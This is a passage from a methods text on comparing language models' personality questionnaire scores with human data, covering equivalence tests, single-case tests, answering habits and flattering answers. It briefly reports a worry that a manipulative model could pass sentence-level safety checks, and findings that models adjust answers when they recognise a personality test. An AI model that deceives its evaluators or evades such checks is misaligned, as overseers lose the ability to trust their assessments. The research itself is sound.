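where the first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 makes the odds on the trait ten times better, a ratio of 1 leaves them where they were, and a ratio below 1 makes them worse.

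Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has human-like traits and an 80% chance that it answers at random. If the model has human-like traits, its scores should look like those of a randomly chosen student. The students' scores for negative emotionality have a standard deviation of 0.76, so if they are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of students score within half a point of the student average. Random answers get that close 76% of the time. If the model's score is within half a point of the average, the likelihood ratio is 0.49/0.76, or 0.65, and the researcher should lower the probability that the model has human-like traits from 20% to 14%.

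A match on agreeableness is stronger evidence. About 58% of students are within half a point of 3.66, compared with 38% of random answerers, so the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises from 20% to 28%. Even a match on all five traits is weak evidence. If the traits are independent, about 4.7% of students and 4.2% of random answerers are within half a point of the average on every trait, so the ratio is 1.1 and the probability rises to 22%. The traits correlate weakly in people, which would raise the 4.7% by about one percentage point. Using a narrower window around each average helps little, since the ratio for all five traits rises only to about 2.5 as the window shrinks towards zero.

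The claim that a model has "a human-like personality" does so badly here because people differ, so a human-like score could be almost anywhere. Before seeing the data, a researcher could make a more specific claim, such as that a model trained on many people's writing will acquire the traits of an average person. This might give a 90% chance of a match on each trait, and a 59% chance of a match on all five. The likelihood ratio for five matches against random answering is then 0.59/0.042, or 14, which raises the probability of the trait from 20% to 78%.

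But random answering may be the wrong alternative to compare against. If the alternative is that the model has learned from text how an average person fills in such questionnaires, and reproduces those answers, the chance of a match on each trait is also 90%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, for one trait or for five, so the match is no evidence that the model has the traits.

### Two early comparisons

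Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, gave six models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, which they called the Machine Personality Inventory, and compared the results with those of 619,150 people. They concluded that two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, "exhibit human-level personality". GPT-3.5 averaged 3.50 on openness, where people averaged 3.44, and 3.58 on agreeableness, where people averaged 3.66.

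Jiang and colleagues recognized that an average alone was not enough, because a model could give the same answer to every item. To catch this, they proposed a second criterion, the standard deviation of one respondent's scored answers for each trait. A respondent with a stable trait should have similar scores across that trait's items after reverse-keying, so the standard deviation should be low. In people it was about 1.0.

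The criterion does detect when a model gives the same answer to every item. BART, an older model, scored 3.00 on openness, only 0.44 from the human average, but its standard deviation was 2.00, the largest possible on this scale. That can only happen if half of the scored answers are 1 and the other half are 5, as they would be for a model that gave the same extreme answer to every item when half the items were reverse-scored.

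GPT-3.5's standard deviations ranged from 1.22 to 1.76, and on four of the five traits they were higher than the 1.41 expected from random answers. This is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3.5 had reached human-level consistency on all five. Their case for Alpaca is better. Its standard deviations were between 0.87 and 1.08, so random answering is unlikely to explain its scores, though the model could still have been imitating people's answers.

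In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to five models, including GPT-4, and thirteen questionnaires on subjects from the Big Five to attitudes to money. They took human results for each questionnaire from earlier publications. For an inventory of masculine and feminine attributes, they say they wanted to find out whether the models' results "significantly deviate" from people's. They also checked the questionnaires by assigning roles to the models and looking at their performance on other tasks, and they present these checks as verifying that the scales are valid for language models.

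Huang and colleagues took their human averages from different groups for different questionnaires. The Big Five averages came from pupils at six Chinese high schools, those for narcissism and two other "dark" traits came from 470 psychology undergraduates in the United States, and those for masculine and feminine attributes came from 151 workers recruited in Canada. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are specific populations that don't represent humanity as a whole. A model that matched every average would therefore have a profile that no single group of people is known to have.

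Recent models match people less well. Shao and colleagues compared nine models with human data on the Big Five and found the most overlap on extraversion. On the other four traits, including emotional stability (negative emotionality reversed), the models generally scored higher than people, and their scores were more concentrated. Even the extraversion result calls for caution, because the models gave no usable answer to 25% of the extraversion items after up to five attempts, and the researchers calculated the scores from the remaining items. The researchers explicitly treat the human data as a benchmark for the distribution of scores, not as evidence of psychological equivalence.

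### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A significance test shows whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero. If the data would not be surprising, the true difference may be zero, or the study may be too small to detect a difference that exists.

Suppose ten unrelated models average 3.33 on agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between models. The standard error of the average is 0.5/√10, or 0.16. The average doesn't differ significantly from the human average of 3.66 (p ≈ .07), but it also doesn't differ significantly from 3.00, the score for giving every item the same answer. Both values are 0.33 away and fall within the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 2.97 to 3.69. A researcher therefore can't conclude that the models are as agreeable as the average student, because the data are equally compatible with a respondent who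 answers 4 to all sixty items.

A poor study, with few models or noisy answers, is less likely to find a significant difference from the human average, which makes it easier to conclude that the models are human-like. A very large study, by contrast, can find a significant difference that is too small to matter.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two averages are about the same. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". The researcher then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to reject the hypothesis that the models' true average is too far below the human average and the other to reject the hypothesis that it is too far above. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for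 the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

To claim equivalence with a margin of 0.2, the researcher would need the interval for the ten models to fall entirely between 3.46 and 3.86. It runs from 3.04 to 3.62, so the researcher can't make that claim. Even if the true average for models were exactly 3.66, the researcher would need about 55 models for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The researcher also has to justify the margin, and could argue that 0.2 is about a third of the standard deviation among students and smaller than the 0.26 difference between Soto and John's two samples on openness.

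An equivalence test makes the claim about averages harder to support, because small or noisy studies no longer pass. It doesn't rule out other causes of an average score. For example, fifty-five models that gave the same answer to every negative emotionality item would all score 3.00. That is 0.11 from the students' average, so they would pass a test with a margin of 0.2.

### Matching more than one average

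A model could match one human average by luck, but it is unlikely to match people on many traits, on whole distributions or on individual items that way. These broader matches therefore rule out some explanations of the scores. How strongly they support the claim that the model has a trait depends on which explanations remain.

A respondent can score close to the human average on several traits just by favouring flattering answers, without having a separate level of each trait. If it answers 3 to half of each trait's items and 2 or 4, whichever is more flattering, to the rest, it scores 3.5 on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and 2.5 on negative emotionality. All five scores are within 0.4 of the students' averages, which also lie on the flattering side of 3. The respondent does have to understand the items well enough to know which answer is flattering.

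Matching item by item is more demanding. Suppose a model's answers to the 60 items correlate .60 with the students' average answers. Random answers would produce a correlation that high less than once in a million attempts, and constant answers have no correlation with anything. The researcher can safely conclude that the content of the items affects the model's answers in a way that resembles people's answers. That supports the claim of a reproducible, human-like pattern of responses, but it doesn't show what produces the pattern.

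A match between whole distributions requires a population of respondents, which researchers often create with persona prompts. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models descriptions of 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items about their work, and asked the models to answer as each employee. They scored how closely the models' answers resembled the real ones on six aspects, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between them and the differences between demographic groups.

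The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that copies how often people choose each answer and how strongly the answers are correlated, then generates new sets of answers at random. They fitted it to other employees' answers, and it scored 0.82. The formula doesn't understand Lithuanian and has no attitude to work, so this degree of resemblance can't be evidence that whatever produced the answers has the attitudes.

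The resemblance was also incomplete, because a simple classifier trained to tell model answers from human ones succeeded almost perfectly for every model. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. The models answered as employees described to them, so the results may not hold for answers given without a persona. But they show why a claim about whole distributions needs a comparison with a statistical baseline as well as with people.

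### Imitation

A language model could match human results perfectly, on every item and every correlation, by imitating human answers, whether or not it has the trait. Language models learn from text that contains an enormous number of self-descriptions, along with questionnaires, scoring keys and published results.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested this knowledge in 21 models with four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items accurately, understood how to score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a specified score. A model that can produce any score on request can produce the average one, but this does not establish that it adjusts its answers when simply asked to describe itself.

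A model can imitate people's answers without recalling the questionnaire word for word. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked their models to recite the Lithuanian items, and none recalled more than 4.7% of them. How much a model recalled was unrelated to how closely its answers resembled people's. This suggests that the resemblance in that study did not come from memorised items, but a model could still draw on general knowledge of how employees talk about their jobs.

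A model could score close to the human average because it has a human-like trait or because it imitates how people describe themselves, and a closer match doesn't show which explanation is right. The two explanations can predict different behavior outside the questionnaire. If a model has only learned how an average person rates "Is helpful and unselfish with others", its rating gives no reason to expect that it will concede as much as an average person when it haggles over a price.

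## What a score far from the human average shows

A score far from the human average doesn't refute the claim that a model has a human-like trait, because some people score far from the average too. For this reason, Sühr and colleagues call the comparison with human averages "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a valid test.

Psychologists write personality questionnaires to tell people apart. When a person scores 1.50 on negative emotionality in a group that averages 2.89, a psychologist concludes that the person is unusually calm, not that the person has no personality. A researcher who believes that a model has a personality can interpret the model's score the same way.

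It is inconsistent to count a match as evidence for the claim but explain away a miss as a different personality. If one result raises the probability of a claim, the opposite result must lower it. With random answering as the alternative, a match on all five traits raised the probability that a model has an average person's traits from 20% to 78%, and a miss would lower it to 10%. For the looser claim that a model has some human-like personality, a miss would lower the probability only from 20% to 19.9%, so the comparison hardly tests that claim.

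### How few people are average

Suppose that five traits are independent and that scores on each are normally distributed. About 38.3% of people score within half a standard deviation of the mean on a given trait, but only 0.8% (0.383⁵) do so on all five. About 15% score within one standard deviation on every trait, and 21% score more than two standard deviations from the mean on at least one.

Real traits are correlated, so someone near the average on one trait is more likely to be near the average on the others. This makes people who are near the average on all of them somewhat more common than if the traits were independent. The table below shows the size of this effect. Its middle column assumes a correlation of .30 between every pair of traits, with negative emotionality reversed so that all the correlations are positive.

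| Share of people | Independent traits | Every pair correlates .30 | Every pair correlates 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 standard deviations on all five | 0.8% | 1.1% | 38% |
| Within 1 standard deviation on all five | 15% | 18% | 68% |
| Beyond 2 standard deviations on at least one | 21% | 19% | 5% |

The last column describes five names for one trait. With modest correlations, the figures stay close to those for independent traits.

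The best-known demonstration of this point is *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952), which used measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel to warn engineers against designing equipment for an average man. Daniels chose ten dimensions that matter for clothing and counted a man as approximately average on a dimension if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which for height meant between roughly 174 and 178 cm. He then eliminated the men who were not average, one dimension at a time. 1,055 men were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest circumference. Sleeve length reduced the group to 143, crotch height to 73 and trunk circumference to 28. Two men were left after nine dimensions, and neither was average on the tenth.

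Body measurements are correlated; tall men, for example, tend to have long arms. If the measurements had been independent, Daniels would have expected about six men to remain after five dimensions, rather than 28. The correlations slowed the elimination, but no man remained after all ten dimensions. His definition of average was strict and he used twice as many dimensions as the Big Five have, so his figures can't be applied directly to personality. But Daniels expected a similar result in almost any group of people, because it follows from ordinary variation in several things at once.

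### Testing a single respondent

A researcher who wants to know whether a model's score is unusual has to compare it with the scores of individual people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe the standard test for this. John Crawford and David Howell popularized it in 1998 among neuropsychologists, who often have to judge whether one patient with a brain injury scores abnormally low compared with a small group of healthy people. The formula is

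$$t = \frac{x - M}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{n+1}{n}}}$$

with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. Here $x$ is the single respondent's score, and $M$, $S$ and $n$ are the mean, standard deviation and size of the comparison sample. $S$ represents the spread between individuals. The square root adds a little for the uncertainty in $M$, which is only an estimate. It equals 1.05 for a sample of ten people and 1.001 for a sample of 470.

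Suppose a model scores 1.50 on negative emotionality. Soto and John's 470 students averaged 2.89, with a standard deviation of 0.76, so

$$t = \frac{1.50 - 2.89}{0.76 \times 1.001} = -1.83$$

The one-tailed p-value is .034. In this test, the p-value also estimates the share of the population that would score below the model, which here is about 3.4% of such students. If the researcher had not predicted the direction of the difference, the two-tailed value of .068 would apply, and the result would not be significant at the usual threshold. With the same mean and spread but only ten students in the sample, the estimated share would rise to 5.7%.

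An easy mistake is to divide by the standard error of the mean, $S/\sqrt{n}$, instead. The standard error here is 0.035, so the same score gives a t of −40. But this calculation tests whether the respondent's score equals the population's average, and hardly anyone's does. A student who scored 2.75 would differ "significantly" from the average (t = −4.0), even though about 43% of students score lower. Applied to ordinary students, this test would classify about 93% of them as different from the student population. With a sample of ten, it would misclassify about half, so collecting more data makes the error worse.

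Trained researchers make errors of this kind. In *Single case research in neuropsychology* (2012), Crawford and Garthwaite examined five t-tests that neuropsychologists had used to compare one patient with a control group. Three were the same test in different forms and had "grossly inflated" false positive rates. They suspected that some of their colleagues were failing to distinguish group studies from single-case studies.

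A confidence interval and a reference range differ in the same way. A 95% confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely a researcher knows the average. A 95% reference range runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of individual scores and shows how much people differ. As the sample grows, the confidence interval keeps narrowing toward zero, while the reference range settles at a width of about four standard deviations. In a sample of a million people, the confidence interval extends only 0.002 standard deviations to either side of the mean, so about 99.8% of people fall outside it. On a ten-item scale, where scores move in steps of 0.1, an interval that narrow usually contains no possible score.

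With a sample that large, a researcher can also skip the formula and count how many people have a more extreme score. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues did this for the tendency to agree with items whatever their content. GPT-4 had a stronger tendency than 89% of about a million people, so its difference from the human average was not statistically significant. If they had used the standard error of the mean, the difference would have seemed enormous.

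### Nine models and 603,322 people

Shao and colleagues compared the Big Five scores of their nine models, tested in April 2026, with a human reference range. From a public dataset of 1,015,341 completed online questionnaires, they kept the 603,322 that had a valid answer to all 50 items and were the only submission from their internet address. For each trait, they took the central 95% of individual scores as the human range, and noted that this was not a confidence interval for the mean. They averaged each model's scores over five runs in Chinese and five in English, then expressed the result in standard deviations from the human mean, using the standard deviation of the human scores.

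The models differed most from people on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and the size of the gap varied by model. Shao and colleagues conclude that each model's scores fall within their own small part of the range of human scores.

They don't infer human-like traits from the models' concentrated and often socially desirable answers, which they think more plausibly result from how developers optimize and deploy the models.

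The procedure gives further reasons for that caution. The instructions told the models to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI system. The models gave no usable answer to 22% of the conscientiousness items and 27% of the emotional stability items, whereas everyone in the human sample had answered every item. The two largest gaps are on these traits, so the models' scores there are based on only about three quarters of the relevant items, and the missing items might differ between models. Each model's score is also an average of ten runs, which removes random error that remains in a person's single score.

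One score outside the central 95% of human scores is unremarkable among nine models tested on five traits. If the traits were independent, 23% of people would fall outside that range on at least one trait, and a random group of nine people would have a 90% chance of including such a person. A shift in the same direction across most of the models is harder to attribute to ordinary differences between individuals. Shared training methods could produce such a shift, which fits the explanation that Shao and colleagues prefer.

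### Ordinary scores in a rare combination

Shao and colleagues compared one trait at a time. A respondent can fall inside the human range on every trait and still have a combination of scores that few people have.

Suppose two traits correlate at .60 in people. Anna scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both, while Ben scores 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other. None of these four scores is unusual on its own, since about 13% of people are at least that far from the mean on a given trait. But people who score high on one of these traits usually score high on the other. About 25% of people have a combination at least as unusual as Anna's, and only 0.4% have one at least as unusual as Ben's.

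These percentages come from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a respondent is from the average profile, allowing for how the traits correlate. The same difference from the average adds more to the distance when it is in a direction in which people vary less. Anna's distance is 1.7 and Ben's is 3.4.

Rittmo and McIntosh also describe a simpler calculation for a gap between two scores, which divides the gap by the standard deviation of such gaps among people. Ben's two scores are 3 standard deviations apart, and the gaps among people have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.6), or 0.89, so his ratio is 3.4. They warn against converting this ratio directly to a probability when the comparison sample is small, because the means and standard deviations are then too uncertain.

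Correlations between traits can also make an odd-looking profile ordinary. A respondent who scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on five independent traits has a rarer profile than 95% of people. If every pair of traits correlates at .30, about 40% of people have profiles at least as unusual as that respondent's. A model with high scores on every desirable trait might therefore be less of an outlier than it appears from each score separately. A researcher needs the correlations in the human sample to find out.

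A model that scores very close to the human average would be unusual if it were a person. With five independent traits, the typical person is at a distance of about 2.1 from the average profile, so a model at a distance of 0.5 would be closer to that profile than more than 99% of people.

### Dark traits as a safety warning

Early researchers sometimes treated a score above the human average as a warning. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?*, gave three models the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire of 27 statements about Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism (excessive self-love) and psychopathy (lack of empathy). They presented each statement with its five answer options in all 120 possible orders, collected three answers per order and averaged the results. For comparison, they pooled data on 7,863 people from ten earlier studies. The numbers in brackets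 below show how far each model scored above the human average, in standard deviations of the human scores.

| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 (0.3) | 3.02 (0.1) | 2.93 (1.3) |
| InstructGPT | 3.60 (1.0) | 3.43 (0.8) | 2.39 (0.5) |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 3.93 (1.5) | 3.36 (0.6) | 3.10 (1.6) |
| Human average | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

All nine scores were above the human average, and Li and colleagues concluded that a relatively negative personality was common among the language models of the time. They saw this as a safety concern because the dark traits predict bullying, cheating and crime in people. They also worried that a manipulative model could pass developers' checks, which mostly looked for toxic language one sentence at a time. InstructGPT and FLAN-T5 had received training meant to make them safer, yet both scored higher than GPT-3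 on Machiavellianism and narcissism.

The scores were weak evidence of manipulation, though it was reasonable to worry that checking single sentences would miss it. Li and colleagues defined the "abnormal range" as anything more than one standard deviation above the human average. If scores are normally distributed, about 16% of people are in that range on any one trait. About 40% are in it on at least one of three independent traits, or 32% if each pair of traits correlates at .50. About 5% of people would exceed the most extreme score in the table, FLAN-T5's for psychopathy. Some of the excess may also have come from the scoring, which counted an answer as agreement if the model merely repeated the statement.

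Li and colleagues also noted that InstructGPT combined good Big Five scores with high scores on dark traits, which they thought might mean good behaviour on the surface and a dark personality underneath. Its agreeableness was about 0.5 standard deviations above the US average, and its Machiavellianism was 1.0 above the pooled human average. If these traits correlated at −.50 in people (an invented figure), about 30% of people would have a combination at least as unusual.

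Other researchers made the same kind of inference from scores below the human average. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) also used the Short Dark Triad and a human average based on 7,863 people. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, scored below that average, and the paper took this as a sign of "higher trustworthiness". Yet in a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and suggested that it might still convey insincerity. Both papers predict how a model will behave from how its scores compare with the human average, but the questionnaire scores don't test that prediction. Li and colleagues also state in the later version that they do not claim that language models have personalities.

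### What an extreme score counts against

A score outside the human range may seem to be evidence about the model, as when a model's agreeableness score is higher than almost any person's.

A score far from the human average is evidence against a narrow claim. Crawford, Garthwaite and Howell, in *On comparing a single case with a control sample*, defend testing the hypothesis that a patient's score is an observation from the population of control scores. For a model, rejecting that hypothesis means that its score is unlike that of a person drawn at random from the comparison sample. This counts against using the model as a stand-in for a typical survey respondent, and against the claim that training on many people's writing gives a model an average person's traits.

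A score far from the human average doesn't show that a language model lacks the trait. When a patient scores far below the healthy range on a memory test, a neuropsychologist usually infers that the patient's memory is poor. That inference depends on the test still measuring memory in that patient. A questionnaire may not measure the trait in a language model.

A score alone can't show whether a model has a trait, because different values in the measurement equation can produce the same score. In that equation, a respondent's average answer is a baseline, plus the loading times the trait level, plus noise. Suppose the human baseline for agreeableness is 3.65, the loading is 0.55 points per standard deviation of the trait (invented values), and a model averages 4.75. The model could have the human baseline and a trait level two standard deviations above the human average. It could also have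 an average trait level and a baseline of 4.75, perhaps because its developer trained it to describe itself kindly. Or it could have a baseline of 4.75 and a loading of zero, in which case the model may not have the trait.

The scale's upper limit can also make an extreme respondent look less unusual. In the US sample that Li and colleagues used for the Big Five, people averaged 3.78 on agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 0.67. A model that gave the most agreeable possible answer to every item would score 5, which is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule that flagged scores more than two standard deviations from the mean could never flag it. Percentiles, which Shao and colleagues used for their human range, avoid this problem as long as few people reach the maximum.

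Weaker claims about a model, such as the claim that its answers follow a reproducible pattern, can still be true when its score is extreme. If the model scores 4.75 every time under the stated conditions, the pattern is reproducible, however few people score that high. Predicting behaviour from scores is harder when many models share the same extreme score. If sixty models all average between 4.7 and 5.0 on agreeableness, a researcher has little variation in scores to relate to differences in how much the models concede in a negotiation. The questionnaire might then be of little use for distinguishing between models, even if it distinguishes well between people.

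## Checking for answering habits

A language model's average of 4.75 on agreeableness may come from an answering habit, a way of choosing answers that doesn't depend on the trait, such as agreeing with everything or picking whatever sounds nicest. Before interpreting any score, a researcher should check for such habits using the raw answers and some extra runs.

| Habit or problem | What to do | Sign of failure |
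|---|---|---|
| Agree bias | Average the raw answers to each kind of item separately | The model agrees with opposite statements |
| Option order | Run the answer scale in both directions | The model picks the same number, so its meaning flips |
| Wording and language | Reword and translate the items and instructions | The score moves by more than the difference of interest |
| Flattering answers | Give the items one at a time, then together | Scores become more flattering when the items come together |
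| No variation | List the answers by item and by run | One number throughout |
| Missing answers | Count them by trait and by keying | They cluster in one trait or one kind of item |

### Agree bias

Agree bias is the tendency to agree with an item whatever it says. To detect it, a questionnaire needs both reverse-keyed items and true-keyed items, for which agreement raises the trait score. Sühr and colleagues measured it in 2023 as

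$$a = \bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{reverse}}$$

where each $\bar s$ is the average answer to one kind of item, after the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed answers. If only the trait affects the answers, the two averages should be about equal and $a$ close to zero. A respondent who answers 5 to everything has a bias of 5 − 1, or 4.

Suppose a model's raw answers average 4.2 on the true-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, so it tends to agree both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. Flipping turns the 3.6 into 2.4, and the bias is the difference between 4.2 and 2.4, which is 1.8. With equal numbers of each kind of item, the trait score is 3.3, which looks ordinary beside the students' average of 3.25. The score would have been 4.2 with only true-keyed items and 2.4 with only reverse-keyed ones.

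Sühr and colleagues compared three models with 1,015,342 people who completed a 50-item Big Five questionnaire online. People's average bias toward agreeing was close to zero. GPT-4's was 0.6, stronger than 89% of people's, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached about 1.5, which fewer than one person in 200 would match. Sühr and colleagues suggested that the bias might come from training on human feedback, if the people who rate a model's answers prefer to be agreed with.

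### Agree bias in newer models

Those three models are long out of date. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude from 2026, with a method that estimates the trait and the habit separately. They write a raw answer as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $k_j$ is +1 for a true-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is the habit and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The trait moves the two kinds of answers in opposite directions, and the habit moves them in the same direction. Half the difference between the raw averages therefore estimates the trait, and half their sum estimates the habit:

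$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac12(\bar R_{\text{true}} - \bar R_{\text{reverse}}), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac12(\bar R_{\text{true}} + \bar R_{\text{reverse}}) - m$$

In the worked case, $\hat\theta$ is 3.3 and $\hat b$ is 0.9, which is half of the bias that Sühr and colleagues' formula gives.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with true-keyed items should agree less with reverse-keyed ones. Among 20,993 people, the correlation between average raw answers to the two kinds of item was negative for every trait, from −.69 to −.82. Among the models it was positive, from .61 to .81. Meyer and colleagues convert a correlation $\rho$ into the answering habit's share of the variation between respondents, $(1+\rho)/2$, which gives 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. The models' correlations stayed positive without the five models that gave every item the same answer.

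Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a general eagerness to please doesn't explain the habit. Most of the models were open ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. The habit's share is also relative, so if developers train their models towards similar traits, even a modest habit can account for most of the remaining differences.

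*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a bias towards "no" in English. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, first naming two options and then rephrasing the same questions to require a yes or a no. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394, but answered "yes" only 1,249 times when asked about that option in a yes/no question. Braun concludes that models favour "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The counts also fit a preference for whichever option came first in the original question, which would make models favour that option less often under every rephrasing. All five models did so, even when rejecting the option required a "yes". For example, when asked whether it *disagreed* with the first option, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, whereas a model consistent with GPT-4o's original choices would have done so 2,129 times.

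The direction of an answering habit may depend on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found in 2026 that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

### Option order, wording and language

If a model answers 4 when 5 means "agree strongly", and still answers 4 when 5 means "disagree strongly", it is choosing a number rather than rating the statement. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how changes to the prompt affected the answers of four model families, with the temperature at zero so that answers changed only when the prompt did. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that gave the model's most common answer. On questions about opinions and values, the average share was .33 when they changed the order of the options, .74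 when they changed the layout, .77 when they changed the option labels and .89 when they paraphrased the instruction. Changing the order also affected answers to factual questions, where the average share was .49. They don't report which model versions they tested, so the figures may not hold for the newest models.

Paraphrasing the items can matter more than paraphrasing the instruction. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the questions markedly shifted Big Five scores in three models. Changing the format can matter even more. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote new items about chatbot habits, such as adding disclaimers. Some were statements to rate, and others described a scenario with four possible responses. The 25 models' rankings on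 the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

Shao and colleagues repeated their questionnaires with a second set of instructions that had the same meaning. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed their answers less than other models did. The two rounds were two months apart, so model updates may explain some of the changes. The models also tended to score higher on extraversion and lower on agreeableness, openness and emotional stability in Chinese than in English. Ye and colleagues point out that such a gap can come from the model, the translation or cultural differences.

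*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats sensitivity to superficial changes as a failure of parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between versions of a test that should be interchangeable. A researcher can estimate this reliability by choosing a set of variants in advance and reporting how much the score varies across them. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) automates the reordering and relabelling. If reversing the scale changes each model's score by half a point, a gap of 0.2 between two models is weak evidence that they differ in the trait.

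### Flattering answers

Socially desirable answering is the tendency to give whichever answer makes the respondent look good. Balanced keying doesn't cancel it, because a respondent with this tendency agrees with "is helpful" and disagrees with "is rude", just as an agreeable respondent would.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, revealed this bias by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. As the batches grew from one item to twenty, GPT-4's agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Its five scores moved by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations, all in the flattering direction. With one item at a time, GPT-4 scored within about 0.35 points of the students in Soto and John's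 sample on every trait, although the questionnaires differ. The same model could therefore look average or unusually virtuous, depending on how many items were in each batch.

Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognise a personality test and adjust their answers. Given five items, GPT-4 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 in the prompt that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers even when it was given only one item. A tendency to agree with items can't explain the whole effect, because it would have made scores less flattering on a version with only reverse-keyed items, where agreeing lowers the score. On that version, the shift was about half as large but still flattering.

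O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found similar shifts on questionnaires about anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. The four models, all from 2024, answered as a random member of the public. Scores were significantly more flattering in 14 of 16 comparisons when the items were presented together rather than one at a time, but GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. O'Malley notes that a longer prompt might also shift answers by making the context more clinical or by mixing items with different emotional tones. Salecha and colleagues' single-item result is evidence that recognition matters in personality tests, but it doesn't rule out these other effects. Neither study shows that the one-item answers are the honest ones. In O'Malley's study, the anxiety and depression items produced scores in the moderate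 to severe range when presented one at a time.

Newer models still have flattering profiles. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 for people. Its extraversion score of 3.10 was close to the human 3.18, so if GPT-5 was giving flattering answers, it didn't do so for every trait.

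*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested how easily nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families can fake good scores. The models answered as 50 invented people, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all five traits shifted significantly in the flattering direction for every model. The researchers then paired the same 60 statements so that both statements in a pair were about equally desirable, and asked the models which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. In this format, the scores matched the assigned personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because pairing halves the number of answers. The experiment did not measure how much models inflate their scores without being told to.

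### Items with no variation

When Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, each model answered most items the same way on every run. A fixed preference for one option could produce this as easily as a stable personality could, so researchers should check whether the repeated answer changes when the response scale is reversed.

The problem doesn't always occur. When Contreras ran each item 30 times per model at a temperature of 1, every model's answers to every item varied.

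### Refusals and missing answers

A model may decline to rate a statement, or reply that it has no feelings to report. In Shao and colleagues' study, the models left 13.3% of items unanswered after up to five attempts. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was higher in English (17.2%) than in Chinese (9.5%). Missing answers also varied by topic. They were common on emotional stability but affected less than 3.4% of the items on dominance or sadistic impulses. A classifier given only the pattern of missing answers could tell which of the nine models had taken the test 67–78% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

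Averaging only the answered items, as Shao and colleagues did, can undo the balanced keying. If the worked case has five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed extraversion items, and the model leaves two of the reverse-keyed ones unanswered, its score rises from 3.3 to 3.5 because its habit of agreeing no longer cancels out. Sühr and colleagues instead scored each missing answer as 3, which would give 3.4 here and lower the measured agree bias from 1.8 to 1.6. Under their method, a model that refused every item would score exactly 3 on every trait.

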